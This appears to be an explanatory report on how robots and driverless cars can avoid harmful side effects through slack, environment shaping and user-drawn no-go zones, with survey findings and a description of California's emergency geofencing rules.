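R_max is the largest possible joint penalty, and Rᵢ is the lowest that robot i could have achieved by itself, for example by carrying a smaller shelf. (The formula leaves out another tiny constant.) Suppose that R and R_max are both 10. Two robots carry large shelves, and either could have brought the penalty down to 6. A third already carries a small shelf and couldn't have lowered the penalty. The values of b are 7, 7 and 5, so the shares are 3.7, 3.7 and 2.6. Each robot then replans separately to reduce its own share. The third robot's share is smaller but not zero, which is slightly unfair because it couldn't have done better.

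Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested this on two TurtleBots, which are small wheeled research robots. The robots encountered harmful states 40.33% of the time with their original plans and 10.33% with the new method. Two rival methods had rates of 38.86% and 46.83%, the second worse than the original plans. The robots had to complete their tasks optimally, so the new method apparently reduced harm without any slack, by choosing among equally good plans. In simulations with 100 robots, the most thorough version of the method took about 6 minutes to compute plans for an underwater task, 19 minutes for a warehouse and nearly five hours for a kitchen.

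In the mock-warehouse trials by Rustagi and colleagues, also with a TurtleBot, one version of the system inferred from an expert's runs which priorities applied where. It scored 0.88 out of 1 for avoiding slippery tiles and 0.99 for keeping out of workers' way, compared with 0.90 and 0.93 when the researchers supplied the priorities. The robot had therefore learned nearly all it needed, although five trials are too few to draw firm conclusions from the differences.

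No person taught the robots about side effects in either TurtleBot experiment. The warehouse robot learned from a simulated expert's runs, and the monitor for the two robots already had a model of the penalties. Anand and Saisubramanian leave studies with real users to future work. There is good evidence that planners can use what they have learned about side effects, including on real machines, but much less evidence that ordinary people can teach them.

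### Choosing a slack value

The estimated slack shows the owner how much expected reward the system would give up to avoid all harm, but not whether that is worthwhile. Saisubramanian and colleagues give an example in which avoiding every side effect takes a slack of 50% of the best expected reward, while half that slack leaves a penalty of only 3. They write that in many problems it may be undesirable to double the slack for such a small reduction in the penalty. The planner would still use the full slack if given it, because it uses its slack for even a tiny gain.

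To guide the user, they suggest that the algorithm could present solutions for several slack values within a range and let the user pick one. For the room with the rug, it could show this:

| Slack | Time | Rug squares soiled | Damage avoided per extra minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 10 minutes | 4 | |
| 1 minute | 11 minutes | 1 | 15 units |
| 4 minutes | 14 minutes | 0 | 1.7 units |

The first minute of slack brings three quarters of the benefit, and each of the other three brings about a ninth as much as the first. An owner who saw only the algorithm's answer, 4 minutes, would not know this. The 15% rule of thumb from the experiments does better here than the exact calculation, since 15% of 10 minutes is 1.5 minutes, which also leads to the 11-minute route. This is luck, because 15% would achieve nothing if the second route took 12 minutes.

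It would be better for the menu to list only the slack values at which the plan changes. Evenly spaced values would repeat routes, because a slack of 2 or 3 minutes gives the same route as a slack of 1, as long as the planner doesn't alternate between routes. The planner could find the values where the plan changes by starting from the fastest plan and repeatedly looking for the fastest one that does less damage than the last. In this room it would find the plans that take 10, 11 and 14 minutes and then stop. A large building may have hundreds of such plans, and the app would have to show a selection.

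The menu should also use terms that the owner understands, such as "one square soiled" instead of "5 units" for damage to a rug.

To automate the choice, a designer could stop adding slack when an extra minute avoids less than a set amount of damage, say 3 units. That threshold is an exchange rate between minutes and damage, which slack was supposed to make unnecessary. With the menu, the owner settles the exchange rate by picking a row.

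The same difficulty arises when avoiding harm comes first and the tolerance applies to the harm. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a paper on software that has to respect norms, gives an example with three actions. The first has an expected violation of 0 and earns 10 points, the second has an expected violation of 0.2 and earns 15, and the third has an expected violation of 1 and earns 20. With no tolerance, the system must take the first. A tolerance of 0.2 lets it earn 5 more points, and raising the tolerance to 1 adds another 5. The method requires an expert to set the tolerance, and the expert can't tell from these numbers alone which value is right.

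How much slack the rug's owner allows may depend on the time of day. Nobody is waiting for the box during working hours, so the owner may as well allow the robot all four minutes and come home to a clean rug. The same person, waiting in the room to unpack, would probably choose one.

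## What changes when zones and slack are used together?

An operator can draw a no-go zone instead of teaching a robot what does damage, and use slack to limit how much time the zone may add to the task.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, proposed a method that can work this way, and the 2022 journal paper describes it in full. The system plans for its task alone and never learns about side effects. A person watches some of its routes and, if they do too much harm, changes the map or the surroundings, and the system plans again. Environment shaping reduces harm with the kind of changes companies already make to buildings to help robots do their tasks. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention that Amazon improved its warehouse layouts for robots, covered skylights to reduce glare and turned air-conditioning units to blow sideways.

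### The two tolerances

The method has a separate tolerance for each side:

- The system's slack, δ_A, is the largest loss in task performance it may accept when it replans after a change.
- The person's threshold, δ_D, is the amount of remaining harm that the person will tolerate.

For the robot with the box, a change is acceptable only if

best time after the change − best time in the original room ≤ δ_A

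The robot here always takes the fastest route still open to it and loses time only when the owner closes a faster one. The slack just limits how much time it can lose this way, whereas the lexicographic planner uses slack to reduce damage.

The table applies this to the room with the rug, assuming the rug has 12 squares. The costs are from the 2022 experiment, in which removing a rug costs 0.4 units per square and covering or blocking it costs 0.2.

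| Change | Cost of the change | Robot's new time | Remaining damage | Slack needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 minutes | 20 | 0 |
| Cover the rug with a sheet | 2.4 | 10 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the rug | 4.8 | 10 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| Block all but one square | 2.2 | 11 minutes | 5 | 1 minute |
| Block the whole rug | 2.4 | 14 minutes | 0 | 4 minutes |

With one minute of slack, the robot can't accept a ban on the whole rug. But if the owner leaves open the one square that the second route crosses, the robot will take the 11-minute route. The robot needs only the map, because the owner has already found the right square to leave open.

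### The loop of planning and shaping

The person starts with a list of possible changes. Each may combine several steps, such as moving a table and removing a rug. The process then runs as follows:

1. The system finds its best plan for the task and shows the person some sample routes.
2. The person works out from the routes what the system will do and estimates the harm. If it is the lowest so far, the person notes the current arrangement as the best.
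3. If the harm is within δ_D, the process stops.
4. Otherwise the person picks the change with the greatest net benefit. If making no change is the best choice, the process stops.
5. The system replans with that change in place. If it can't complete the task within δ_A, the person undoes the change and tries another. If it can, the process returns to step 2 with the new sample routes.

The person tries each change separately on the original room, so two changes that work only together must be listed as a single item.

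The net benefit in step 4 is

harm now − harm after the change − cost of the change

The owner's effort has to be measured in the same units as the harm, although the owner may spread it over many runs. Slack means the owner doesn't have to decide how much damage a minute is equivalent to, but they now have to decide this for the effort of rolling up a rug.

The formula also leaves out the robot's time. In the table, covering the rug with a sheet and blocking it both have a net benefit of 20 − 2.4 = 17.6, although blocking it adds four minutes to every run. If the slack allows four minutes, the method ranks the two options equally. An owner who cares about the delay can set a lower slack or count the delay as part of the cost.

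The person estimates the harm after a change by assuming that the robot will keep to its present plan. This is reasonable for a sheet but wrong for a ban, which is meant to make the robot find another route. That route might lead past a vase, and the person finds this out only when the robot replans and shows its new routes. The loop therefore has to test a change before the person settles on it.

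If the person estimates the harm correctly, the final arrangement is never more harmful than the original, and the system can still do its task within its slack. But the harm may remain above the person's threshold, either because no change on the list reduces it enough or because the drawbacks of the changes that would outweigh their benefits.

Saisubramanian and colleagues call a change *robust* if it keeps harm within the threshold for every plan the slack permits, including plans the system didn't choose. Covering the rug is robust because no route can then soil it. Moving the rug off the direct route may not be, since a slightly slower route could cross its new position. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) uses a related idea, in which an observer alters the surroundings to constrain an agent's behaviour, assuming that the agent's plan may be worse than its best one by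 up to a fixed amount.

### Changes that leave the plan untouched

The sheet needs no slack because it doesn't affect the robot's plan. Saisubramanian and colleagues call such a change *policy-preserving*. If the person alters only features of the surroundings that don't affect the system's plan, the plan that was best before the change is still best afterwards, as long as the system always breaks ties the same way.

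The robot damaged the rug because its model leaves the rug out. For the same reason, the damage is easy to prevent, since the owner can cover, move or remove the rug without changing anything the robot uses to plan.

Such changes can also remove harm that the robot can't avoid. If a rug covers the whole floor, a sheet still prevents all the damage. The changes can also prevent harm that builds up over several actions. One crossing may leave no mark on the rug, while five in a row wear a track in it. The learning methods can't represent this because they attach a penalty to each push. A person who watches whole routes can see the wear and put down a sheet.

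A change that preserves the plan in the robot's model may still affect how the robot performs. For example, a loose sheet could bunch up under the box and slow it down, and the model would not include that. The owner also can't easily tell in advance whether a change will preserve the plan, because that depends on the model, which the owner usually can't inspect.

### The box-pushing experiment

The 2022 paper tests shaping on a simulated 15 by 15 grid with a rug and a vase. A push succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise slides to the right. Soiling the rug or knocking over the vase carries a penalty of 5. The list has 24 possible changes, including adding a protective sheet, moving the vase to a corner for 1 unit, removing the rug, and blocking access to both objects. Every change except blocking access preserves the plan.

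Both tolerances were zero, so the robot could not lose any time and the person accepted no harm. After watching at most five routes, the simulated person could choose a change that preserved the plan and prevented all the harm.

They also tried a version that tests no more than three changes. It compares the resulting arrangements using the Jaccard measure of overlap, which Sprute and colleagues used to score hand-drawn borders. If two changes produce arrangements that are too similar, it drops the more expensive change. This version performed about as well as searching the full list. The table shows how many changes each version tested when the harm was avoidable.

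| Routes observed before each change | Changes tested, full list | Changes tested, limit of three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 10 or 20 | 2 | 1 |
| 50 or 100 | 6 | 3 |

Watching more routes led to more testing. One likely reason is that a box seldom slides several times in one run, so only long observation reveals the rarer accidents that show a seemingly sufficient change is not enough.

With a slack of zero, the robot could accept a no-go zone only if it had another route that was just as fast. The experiment therefore provides good evidence for sheets and rearranged vases but little about zones. It also disadvantaged the rival method, in which a person disapproved of harmful actions and the robot stopped using them. The robot had to ignore this feedback if the resulting plan took any longer than the original. The robot's model also lacked the details needed to learn what caused the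 harm.

### Speed limits and potholes

The driving experiment tests zones more directly. A car crosses a grid of 25 by 15 squares, at a cost of 1 for a fast move and 2 for a slow one. Driving fast through a shallow pothole gives the passenger a bumpy ride, with a penalty of 2. A deep pothole may damage the car, and the penalty is 5. The grid has four zones, and the person can choose from two kinds of change:

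- Lower the speed limit, so that the car can't use fast moves in one zone, in the zones with shallow potholes or anywhere. This costs 0.5 units for each pothole in the area.
- Fill all the potholes, all the deep ones or the deep ones in a single zone. This costs 2 units per pothole and preserves the plan.

A lower speed limit is a weaker kind of no-go zone because it bans fast moves in an area but leaves the area open. The car still needs slack to obey it, since slow moves cost more. Suppose a trip takes 40 moves, and each move costs 1 if fast and 2 if slow. An all-fast trip costs 40, so a slack of 25% allows a cost of 50, which is enough for ten slow moves. A limit in a zone where the car makes eight moves would raise the cost to 48, which is within the slack, but a limit everywhere would raise it to 80, which is far over.

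The researchers varied the car's slack from 0 to 25% of the original trip cost and the person's threshold from 0 to 25% of the original harm. Raising the slack reduced the harm more than changing the threshold did. At 25% slack, the harm disappeared whatever the threshold. The cost of the trip also depended mainly on the slack.

Somebody could fill every pothole without slowing the car down, but the car still needed slack, probably because of the cost of repairs. Filling a shallow pothole costs 2 units and prevents 2 units of harm per trip, so it has no net benefit, and filling them all includes potholes that the car never crosses. If the person spread the cost over more trips, repairs would be more worthwhile and the car would need less slack.

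The formula for net benefit can also lead to a wasteful speed limit. Suppose the zone with eight moves has only one pothole, which is deep and on the car's route. The net benefit of lowering the limit is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, and that of filling the hole is 5 − 2 = 3. Lowering the limit therefore ranks higher, even though it adds 8 to the cost of every trip and filling the hole adds nothing. A smaller zone would help, because slowing down only at the pothole would add 1.

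With the slack at 25% and the threshold at zero, a search of the full list prevented all the harm after observing ten routes. A version limited to testing four changes reduced the harm further with more routes, but never eliminated it. Testing only four had worked well for box-pushing, where many of the 24 changes solved the problem. On the road fewer changes were good enough, so skipping some was riskier.

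### Speed zones in working software

Operators can already draw speed zones for some robots. Nav2, an open-source navigation package, lets them shade areas on a copy of the robot's map. A 25% grey shade limits the robot to 75% of its top speed, and 50% grey limits it to half. The developer Alex, in *[Nav2] Speed Restriction Support Now Available*, gives the example of a warehouse with boxes of crystal vases in one corner, where a robot should work at half speed. Percentages are easy to set for a single robot, but absolute limits would suit a mixed fleet better, because the same shade lets a fast robot go faster than a slow one.

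Unlike the speed zones in the driving experiment, Nav2's take effect only after the route planner has chosen a path. When the robot enters a shaded area, the software sends the lower limit to the controller, the program that drives the robot along its path. Suppose a corridor takes 30 seconds at full speed and 60 at half speed, while a detour takes 45. A planner that accounted for the limit would choose the detour, but one that ignored it would choose the corridor, which would take 60 seconds. The speed filter has no slack either, so an operator has to check separately that the limits don't slow the job too much.

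### What the person has to get right

Shaping relies on the person predicting the system's behavior from a few routes. An owner who has seen the robot cross the room five times may not know what it does after a rare slip. The person must also be able to make the change. Covering a rug is easy, and surveys have found users generally willing to make such small changes, but few people can fill a pothole. Testing many changes takes time, and a system with a large model may need a lot of computation each time it replans.

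Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan (2024), in *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design*, object that shaping demands too much human intervention and have software choose the changes to the environment instead. In their example, a person asks a robot to water plants and expects it to use a pail. The robot uses a hose, splashes the hot lamps and starts a fire. The software models the final state the person expects and counts the facts that differ from the one the robot would produce. It then looks for the smallest set of changes, such as removing the hose, that makes a perfect match possible and keeps the worst mismatch below a limit.

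On five standard sets of planning problems, the method took about 4 to 118 seconds per problem, while searching through the possible changes one by one took 18 to 454 seconds. But the method requires the robot's model and the person's model to contain the same facts. A robot whose model doesn't include the rug has no entry for "the rug is dirty", so this method couldn't replace the owner in the running example.

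A lasting change can also interfere with other work. If the owner blocks the rug on a map that the box-pushing robot shares with a vacuum, the vacuum will stop cleaning it. A low speed limit that protects one car from potholes also delays every other car on the road. The 2022 method assumes that one system repeats one task, so its slack doesn't cover these losses. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) does consider several agents that share a space, each of which must stay within a given slack of its best performance. But those agents learn from human feedback, and nobody rearranges their surroundings.

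Both shaping experiments were simulations that started with a fixed list of possible changes and their costs. A real owner would first have to think of the changes, such as using the sheet.

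## Do users accept marking zones and slower work?

Every remedy so far relies on a user who is willing to draw a line, answer questions, put down a sheet or wait longer for the job. In 2021 Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein asked people whether they would do such things, and most said yes. But agreeing was easy, because none of the respondents had to mark a zone or wait for anything.

### The 2021 survey

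The researchers recruited 500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After a first questionnaire about their English and familiarity with AI, the researchers invited 300 of them to fill out two more, one about a household robot and one about a driverless car.

In *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, 2021), respondents had to imagine side effects of a Roomba and a car. The Roomba sprayed water on the wall while cleaning the floor. The car drove fast through potholes, which made the ride bumpy, or braked so hard at stop signs that it jerked its passengers. Each questionnaire produced 183 valid responses.

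Saisubramanian and Zilberstein give percentages for what appears to be the same survey, although they count 180 valid responses for each system. They invited only people over 30, because they considered this group less likely to game a survey, and threw out any questionnaire completed in less than a minute.

| Question | Household robot | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Would tolerate the side effect | 77% | 88% for bumps, 57% for hard braking |
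| Average tolerance, from 1 to 5 | 3.06 | 3.17 |
| Trust in the system unaffected | 52% | 51% |
| Trust may suffer if the problem continues | 34% | 43% |
| Would make a change to reduce the harm | 74% (a protective sheet) | 92.5% (a pothole sensor) |
| Of those, would also pay for it | 64% (at $10) | 62% (at $50) |

Severity made a large difference. The share of people who would tolerate potholes and the share who would tolerate hard braking differed by about 30 percentage points, far more than chance would explain in a sample of this size. The average tolerance scores are close to the middle of the scale, which suggests that people put up with these effects but aren't happy about them. In Saisubramanian's summary, users accept mild to moderate side effects but want the system to reduce them as much as possible.

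The answers about trust give manufacturers a reason to offer some remedy. About half the respondents would trust the system as much as before, but a third of all respondents in one case and over two fifths in the other might lose trust if the problem never improved. An owner may forgive a robot that soils the rug once, but may conclude that it can't learn if it is still doing so after six months.

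The payment figures are higher than they would be for all respondents, because they cover only people who had already agreed to make the change. Of all respondents, about 48% would buy the sheet and 57% would buy the sensor.

### Safe regions and longer routes

Respondents were also willing to help the system by giving feedback or specifying "regions of safe operation". Saisubramanian reports no percentages for these answers and describes feedback as the simplest form of interaction.

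A region of safe operation is close to a list of permissions, whereas a no-go zone is an entry on a list of bans, and one can take much more work than the other. In a six-room home, an owner who is concerned about only one bedroom can ban it by drawing a line across the door, but would have to name the other five rooms to permit them. To protect a rug in the middle of the living room, the owner has to trace an outline either way. People who would happily tick "kitchen" and "hall" in an app may not want to trace outlines, even though beginners in Sprute's experiments needed only about 40 seconds with a tablet. The survey therefore supports permission lists more directly than it supports zones.

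The survey also asked about what the researchers call bounded sub-optimal behaviour, such as taking a longer route, which is the question closest to slack. Respondents were generally willing to accept it, more so from the car than from the Roomba. Saisubramanian's explanation is that human drivers also take longer routes to avoid bumpy roads.

Respondents approved of the slower vacuum less than the slower car, even though a slower car delays its passenger on every trip and a slower vacuum often keeps nobody waiting. *Domestic Robots and the Dream of Automation* (Schneiders, Kanstrup and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study by Jodi Forlizzi in which families with a Roomba did other chores, such as dusting, while it cleaned the floor. If respondents had mainly been thinking about lost time, they should have approved of the vacuum more. Perhaps they were judging whether the behaviour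 seemed sensible, and a detour round potholes is easier to understand than a robot taking the long way across a room. An app could help by telling the owner why the robot is taking a detour.

The answers about the pothole sensor also suggest that users would accept slower work. The sensor detects potholes and limits the car's speed, so the 92.5% who would install one were agreeing to some delay. But the question, as Saisubramanian and Zilberstein describe it, doesn't specify how long the delay would be. Someone who accepts 20 extra seconds may reject 10 extra minutes, and an owner choosing a slack value has to decide how much delay to accept. In the room with the rug, the survey gives some reason to think that owners would accept the 11-minute route, but it doesn't show whether they would accept the 14-minute one.

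All the answers are stated preferences about systems that most respondents had presumably never used, so they may overstate how patient people would be with a real robot. To find out how much slack people accept in practice, a researcher could lend households a robot with an adjustable slack, set it to one minute in some homes and four in others, and record who changes the setting or switches the robot off. A similar trial of zones could record how many households draw one, and how many redraw it after the robot has rebuilt its map.

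### After people have seen the damage

Reading about a wet wall is also different from watching a machine do damage. *Failure Is an Option* describes an experiment in which participants watched a Baxter robot pack groceries, with a real risk to property and to themselves, and could react. In another in-person study with a grocery-packing robot, people helped the robot about 60% of the time after seeing it cause damage or pose a threat, compared with about 81% otherwise.

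Owners usually learn that they need a zone by finding damage, which may be when they are least willing to help the robot. Drawing a zone is different from helping a failing robot, but this still gives manufacturers a reason to offer zones during setup, before anything has gone wrong.

Some owners may stop using the robot. Saisubramanian warns that people may abandon a system even if it does the task better than a human, citing 2015 experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey looked for a way to prevent this. Participants were paid for accuracy in forecasting students' test scores, and could choose to rely on a statistical model that was imperfect but usually better than they were. More of them chose the model if they could adjust its forecasts. The size of the allowed adjustment hardly mattered, since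 a limit of 2 percentile points attracted about as many people as a limit of 10. Participants who could adjust the forecasts also made better ones, because more of them used the model.

If the same holds for robots, giving owners even a small choice could make them much more accepting. An owner who picks between 10, 11 and 14 minutes on a menu has very little control over how the robot moves, but after choosing the 11-minute route may be more willing to accept the one square it soils. Even a zone drawn too large, which adds two minutes to every run, might be worth having if the owner would otherwise stop using the robot.

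However, results from forecasting may not carry over to robots. A participant who adjusts a forecast sees the new number at once, but an owner who raises the slack from one minute to two in the room with the rug will see no change unless the planner alternates between routes, and might well decide that the setting is broken.

### Who writes the robot's rules

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) studied control over home robots more directly in *Preserving Sense of Agency*. They showed 21 people a video of a household robot and described four versions of it. For each version, participants rated six statements about matters such as control, predictability and responsibility on a five-point scale. The average rating measures their sense of agency, meaning how much they would feel in control of what the robot does and of the consequences.

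Yang and colleagues then estimated how much the rating fell if the robot acted by itself, if a third party programmed or steered it, and if both were true. The estimates are −0.865 for acting by itself and −1.996 for a third party, with 0.980 added back when the two occur together. Compared with a robot that the user steers, this gives the following changes:

| Version of the robot | Acts by itself | Third party involved | Change in sense of agency |
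|---|---|---|---|
| User steers it by remote control | No | No | 0 |
| User teaches it, then it works alone | Yes | No | −0.87 |
| Outside professional steers it | No | Yes | −2.00 |
| Fully autonomous, programmed by its maker | Yes | Yes | −1.88 |

People objected much less to a robot acting by itself than to somebody else deciding how it acted. Their second choice, after a robot they steered, was one that worked alone once they had taught it.

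A no-go zone is a rule the user writes, so it may add to this feeling of control even though the robot still works alone. The same reasoning suggests that owners would feel less in control if the manufacturer chose the zones, or if the robot worked them out without asking. The effect of slack is less clear, because the owner sets the amount but the planner determines how it is used.

The study didn't test zones or slack, so these are inferences. The version that people taught also included a controller for taking over if they were unhappy with it, which may explain some of its good score. Eighteen of the 21 participants were women, all were between 18 and 34, and none used the four versions at home.

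In the second part of the study, participants ranked the four versions for household jobs with different risks. The jobs included bringing in the mail, feeding the dog, fetching medicine for someone recovering from surgery, and making a snack for a child with allergies. As the risk rose, participants gave more weight to keeping control. Some would still accept an outside operator for a risky job if they trusted the operator.

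This preference agrees with the advice to reserve slack for mild side effects. A parent who wants to control every step of preparing an allergic child's snack would probably prefer a ban on nuts to "as few nuts as possible within one extra minute".

### The work that limits create

People ask for zones when researchers let them design a robot's rules. In *It's like a pet… but my pet doesn't collect data about me* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 15 American households (36 people aged 3 to 67) visited a laboratory furnished as a living room. Each household met Temi, a wheeled robot steered by a researcher, and used a floor plan of its own home to agree on where such a robot could go.

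Almost every household suggested limits on where or when a robot could operate. Some wanted it to keep to fixed paths or ask before entering certain rooms, and some wanted it to work only when nobody was at home. Their main worry was privacy, so the results don't show how many would draw a zone to protect a rug. But people came up with these limits themselves, which is stronger evidence of demand than if they had agreed to them in a survey.

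Participants often wanted limits that were more complicated than a fixed zone on a map. One had wanted to be alone while watching films the night before, and thought that even having the robot in the room would have felt strange. A fixed zone could not have handled this, because the robot is allowed in the same living room on other days. Participants also pointed out that whether the robot should be in a room depends on what it is doing there. One suggested leaving the robot off at night but using an app to turn its routine on or off when needed.

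Choosing where the robot should wait raised similar problems. Many households suggested a shared space such as the living room. In one family, two sons ruled that out because their father was always there and wouldn't like it, and one of them proposed the basement.

Several participants disliked the idea of organising their day around the robot's paths and schedule, and one compared it to being "held hostage" at home. Detour times don't include this drawback of zones. If a robot may use the hall only from 2 to 3 in the afternoon, somebody has to keep the hall clear at that time.

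Control also takes effort. One participant objected to having to tell a robot "over and over again" what it mustn't record. Others accepted one or two months of training, as long as the robot showed progress. Some households proposed checking what the robot had stored every night, while others thought once a month was more realistic. If each check took two minutes, nightly checks would take about 12 hours a year. Li and colleagues also found that participants who had designed a protection wouldn't necessarily use it in their own home, partly because they doubted that the robot's benefits would justify the extra work.

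The planning models leave out whose time zones and slack take up. A person has to draw a zone and update it whenever the map or the furniture changes. Slack mostly takes up the robot's time, so it inconveniences an owner who is out all day less than even a quick drawing job would. An owner who is waiting for the box and bans the rug has to draw the zone and then also wait through the detour on every run.

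Research on robot owners confirms that such work is part of owning a robot. Schneiders and colleagues studied 24 Danish households with robot vacuums, mops or lawnmowers through interviews and home tours, and gave some of them robots to try. Two of the study's three themes are how the robots fit the physical home and how people step in when something breaks down. Schneiders and colleagues also cite Forlizzi and DiSalvo's earlier finding that owners had to adapt their homes so that a robot vacuum could do its job.

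A robot can replace one kind of work with another. Guri Verne studied the use of a robot lawnmower in her own garden. According to Schneiders and colleagues' summary, the mower reduced manual gardening but added jobs for an engineer or electrician, and adapting the garden to it changed the layout in unexpected ways. Many owners may think this a good trade, particularly if they like gadgets. Schneiders and colleagues recruited partly through Facebook groups for robot owners, so their participants were probably keener than most on making a robot work.

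In 21 of the 24 households, the interviewee was the person mainly responsible for the robot. Earlier research on smart homes also found that one member usually looked after the technology because the others lacked the interest or the skill. The person responsible for the robot will probably draw the zones and choose the slack, although these choices affect everyone in the household.

### When one person waits and another bears the harm

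Both systems in the 2021 survey had side effects that fell mainly on the person using them. Other cases divide the harm and the delay between different people:

| Case | Who bears the harm | Who bears the delay |
|---|---|---|
| A vacuum sprays its owner's wall | The owner | The owner |
| A car jolts its passenger over potholes | The passenger | The passenger |
| A robot pushes one housemate's box over another's rug | The owner of the rug | The owner of the box |
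| A car splashes a pedestrian | The pedestrian | The passenger |

The survey covers only the first two rows. A passenger's willingness to take a longer route for a smoother ride doesn't show whether they would take one to avoid splashing a pedestrian. The passenger's tolerance also has no bearing on how much splashing the pedestrian should put up with.

The usual model of slack makes this harder to notice. Saisubramanian and colleagues base the penalty for a side effect on how much the *user* tolerates it. If the car's user doesn't care about splashing pedestrians, the penalty is zero, and the planner won't slow down to avoid it even with an hour of slack. A fairer design would base the penalty on how much the pedestrians mind. But the user could still set the slack to zero, so the pedestrians would depend on the user's goodwill.

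There is some evidence of goodwill toward other people. The households that Li and colleagues studied worried about guests and about outsiders such as a mail carrier, and about half of them wanted to restrict what guests could do with the robot. Some participants felt uneasy about a robot recording guests without permission, and suggested unplugging it or asking for their consent first. Several were also concerned for themselves, wondering whether they would be blamed if the robot made a mistake. These concerns involve people whom the household knows or at least meets at the door, and may not extend to pedestrians whom a passenger will never see again.

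Suppose instead that everyone affected has a veto. The robot then has to obey every ban anyone sets and stay within the smallest slack anyone allows. If one housemate bans the whole rug and the other will wait only one extra minute for the box, no plan satisfies both, because the ban leaves only the 14-minute route and the slack allows at most 11 minutes. Either the rug's owner gives up one square, or the box's owner waits three minutes past their limit. Two people who share a home can easily settle this, perhaps by agreeing on a clean rug during the week and a fast delivery on Saturdays.

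Whose preference should count more depends partly on how severe the harm is. When the harm is mild and repairable, it seems fair to weigh it against the delay, perhaps with the owner of the box paying to clean the rug. When it is serious, the person at risk has the better claim to decide, because a few saved minutes can't make up for an injury. That person's veto is in effect a no-go zone, and the user's slack shouldn't be able to override it.

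Vetoing and bargaining both require the people concerned to know about each other and have some way to change the settings. A housemate can get access to the app, and a guest can ask the host to switch the robot off. A pedestrian beside a puddle can't bargain with the passengers of every passing car, so any limit that protects pedestrians has to be in place before the cars arrive and apply to passengers who never agreed to it.

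## What happens when authorities draw the zones?

A public authority can close a street to every driverless car at once, whether or not the passengers agree. It sets a geofence, a boundary in geographic coordinates that a vehicle or drone is meant not to cross. Since 1 July 2026, California has let police officers, firefighters and dispatchers close an area to driverless cars at a few minutes' notice. By contrast, the drone manufacturer DJI has stopped blocking its drones from flying into restricted areas. Between January 2024 and January 2025, it replaced the block, which had been in place for years, with a warning that the pilot can dismiss.

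### The incidents behind California's rules

In January 2023, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked the state not to let the robotaxi company Waymo run a commercial service throughout the city. Its letter described emergency calls about driverless cars that obstructed traffic by stopping for minutes to hours, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing.

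That August, the state allowed Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, to operate commercially around the clock. Within days its cars had blocked emergency responders and stalled at intersections, and one had collided with a fire engine. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits, could then penalize a company only by suspending or revoking its permit. At first it did neither and got Cruise to agree to halve its fleet. In October a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and the DMV revoked the permit after claims that Cruise had misrepresented the crash.

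San Francisco's public safety officials took their concerns to the legislature, which passed Assembly Bill 1777 in 2024. The law had not yet taken effect when power failed in the city on 20 December 2025. Nearly 130,000 people lost electricity and traffic signals went dark across about a third of the city, according to CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*. Driverless cars stopped in intersections and blocked major streets.

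The Assembly counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more by Waymo's fleet. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive himself. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo project manager accepted "full responsibility for the communication gaps", according to CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week*. Waymo has also updated its cars to handle dark traffic signals better.

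### How a directive reaches the cars

The new law's text, in Counsel Stack's *California § 38751*, calls the directive an "emergency geofencing message". It works in four steps:

1. A police force, fire department or dispatch centre notifies the company that it wants to be able to send messages. The company has 30 business days to supply whatever information the officials need.
2. When an emergency occurs, an official sends a message that identifies the location and gives an initial duration.
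3. Within two minutes of receiving it, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.
4. The restriction lasts for the stated time, and an official can extend it.

When an official closes an area to autonomous cars, those inside have to leave and those outside have to stay out, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The official doesn't need special equipment to give the order, because the law allows any commonly available means of communication.

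The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* gives the company two minutes to "issue direction to its fleet". Neither this rule nor the statute sets a time by which the cars must be out. The DMV's announcement could be misread as setting one, because it mentions directing fleets "to leave the identified areas within two minutes".

The California DMV chose that wording deliberately. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters objected that an earlier draft's definition of an avoidance area went further than the statute. The DMV agreed and rewrote the definition so that the duty is to issue the direction.

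The difference matters at a fire. A car at 25 miles per hour covers about 0.8 miles in two minutes, so one that is half a mile away when the message arrives could reach the fire before the company has to act. A car already inside the area might get its instruction after two minutes and need another three to drive out. The company would have complied in full, but the car would have been in the area for five minutes after the message.

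The law also leaves the shape of the zone open. An official may identify the location by coordinates, a street address or an intersection, and the statute sets no default radius. If a dispatcher sends only the name of an intersection, someone has to decide whether the cars should avoid the intersection, the block or the neighbourhood. Fire departments and companies would do well to settle this during the 30-day preparation, when they are not under time pressure.

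An emergency here means a sudden, unexpected event that requires immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. A burst gas main qualifies, but a parade announced months ahead doesn't seem to, unless something goes wrong during it.

### When a car can't leave

If no-go zones block every route, a household robot can stop and wait for its owner. But a driverless car that stops at a fire may block the fire engine, so the California rules provide for a person to take over.

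The company must staff a free telephone line for emergency officials and answer it within 30 seconds whenever its cars are on public roads. Each driverless car needs a two-way voice device as well, through which an official standing beside it can reach the company's staff within 30 seconds. Those staff must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs or let the official move it. If the car has an override system for someone at the scene, the company has to give police and firefighters access to it and train them to use it. (The voice-device and override requirements don't apply to heavy freight trucks.)

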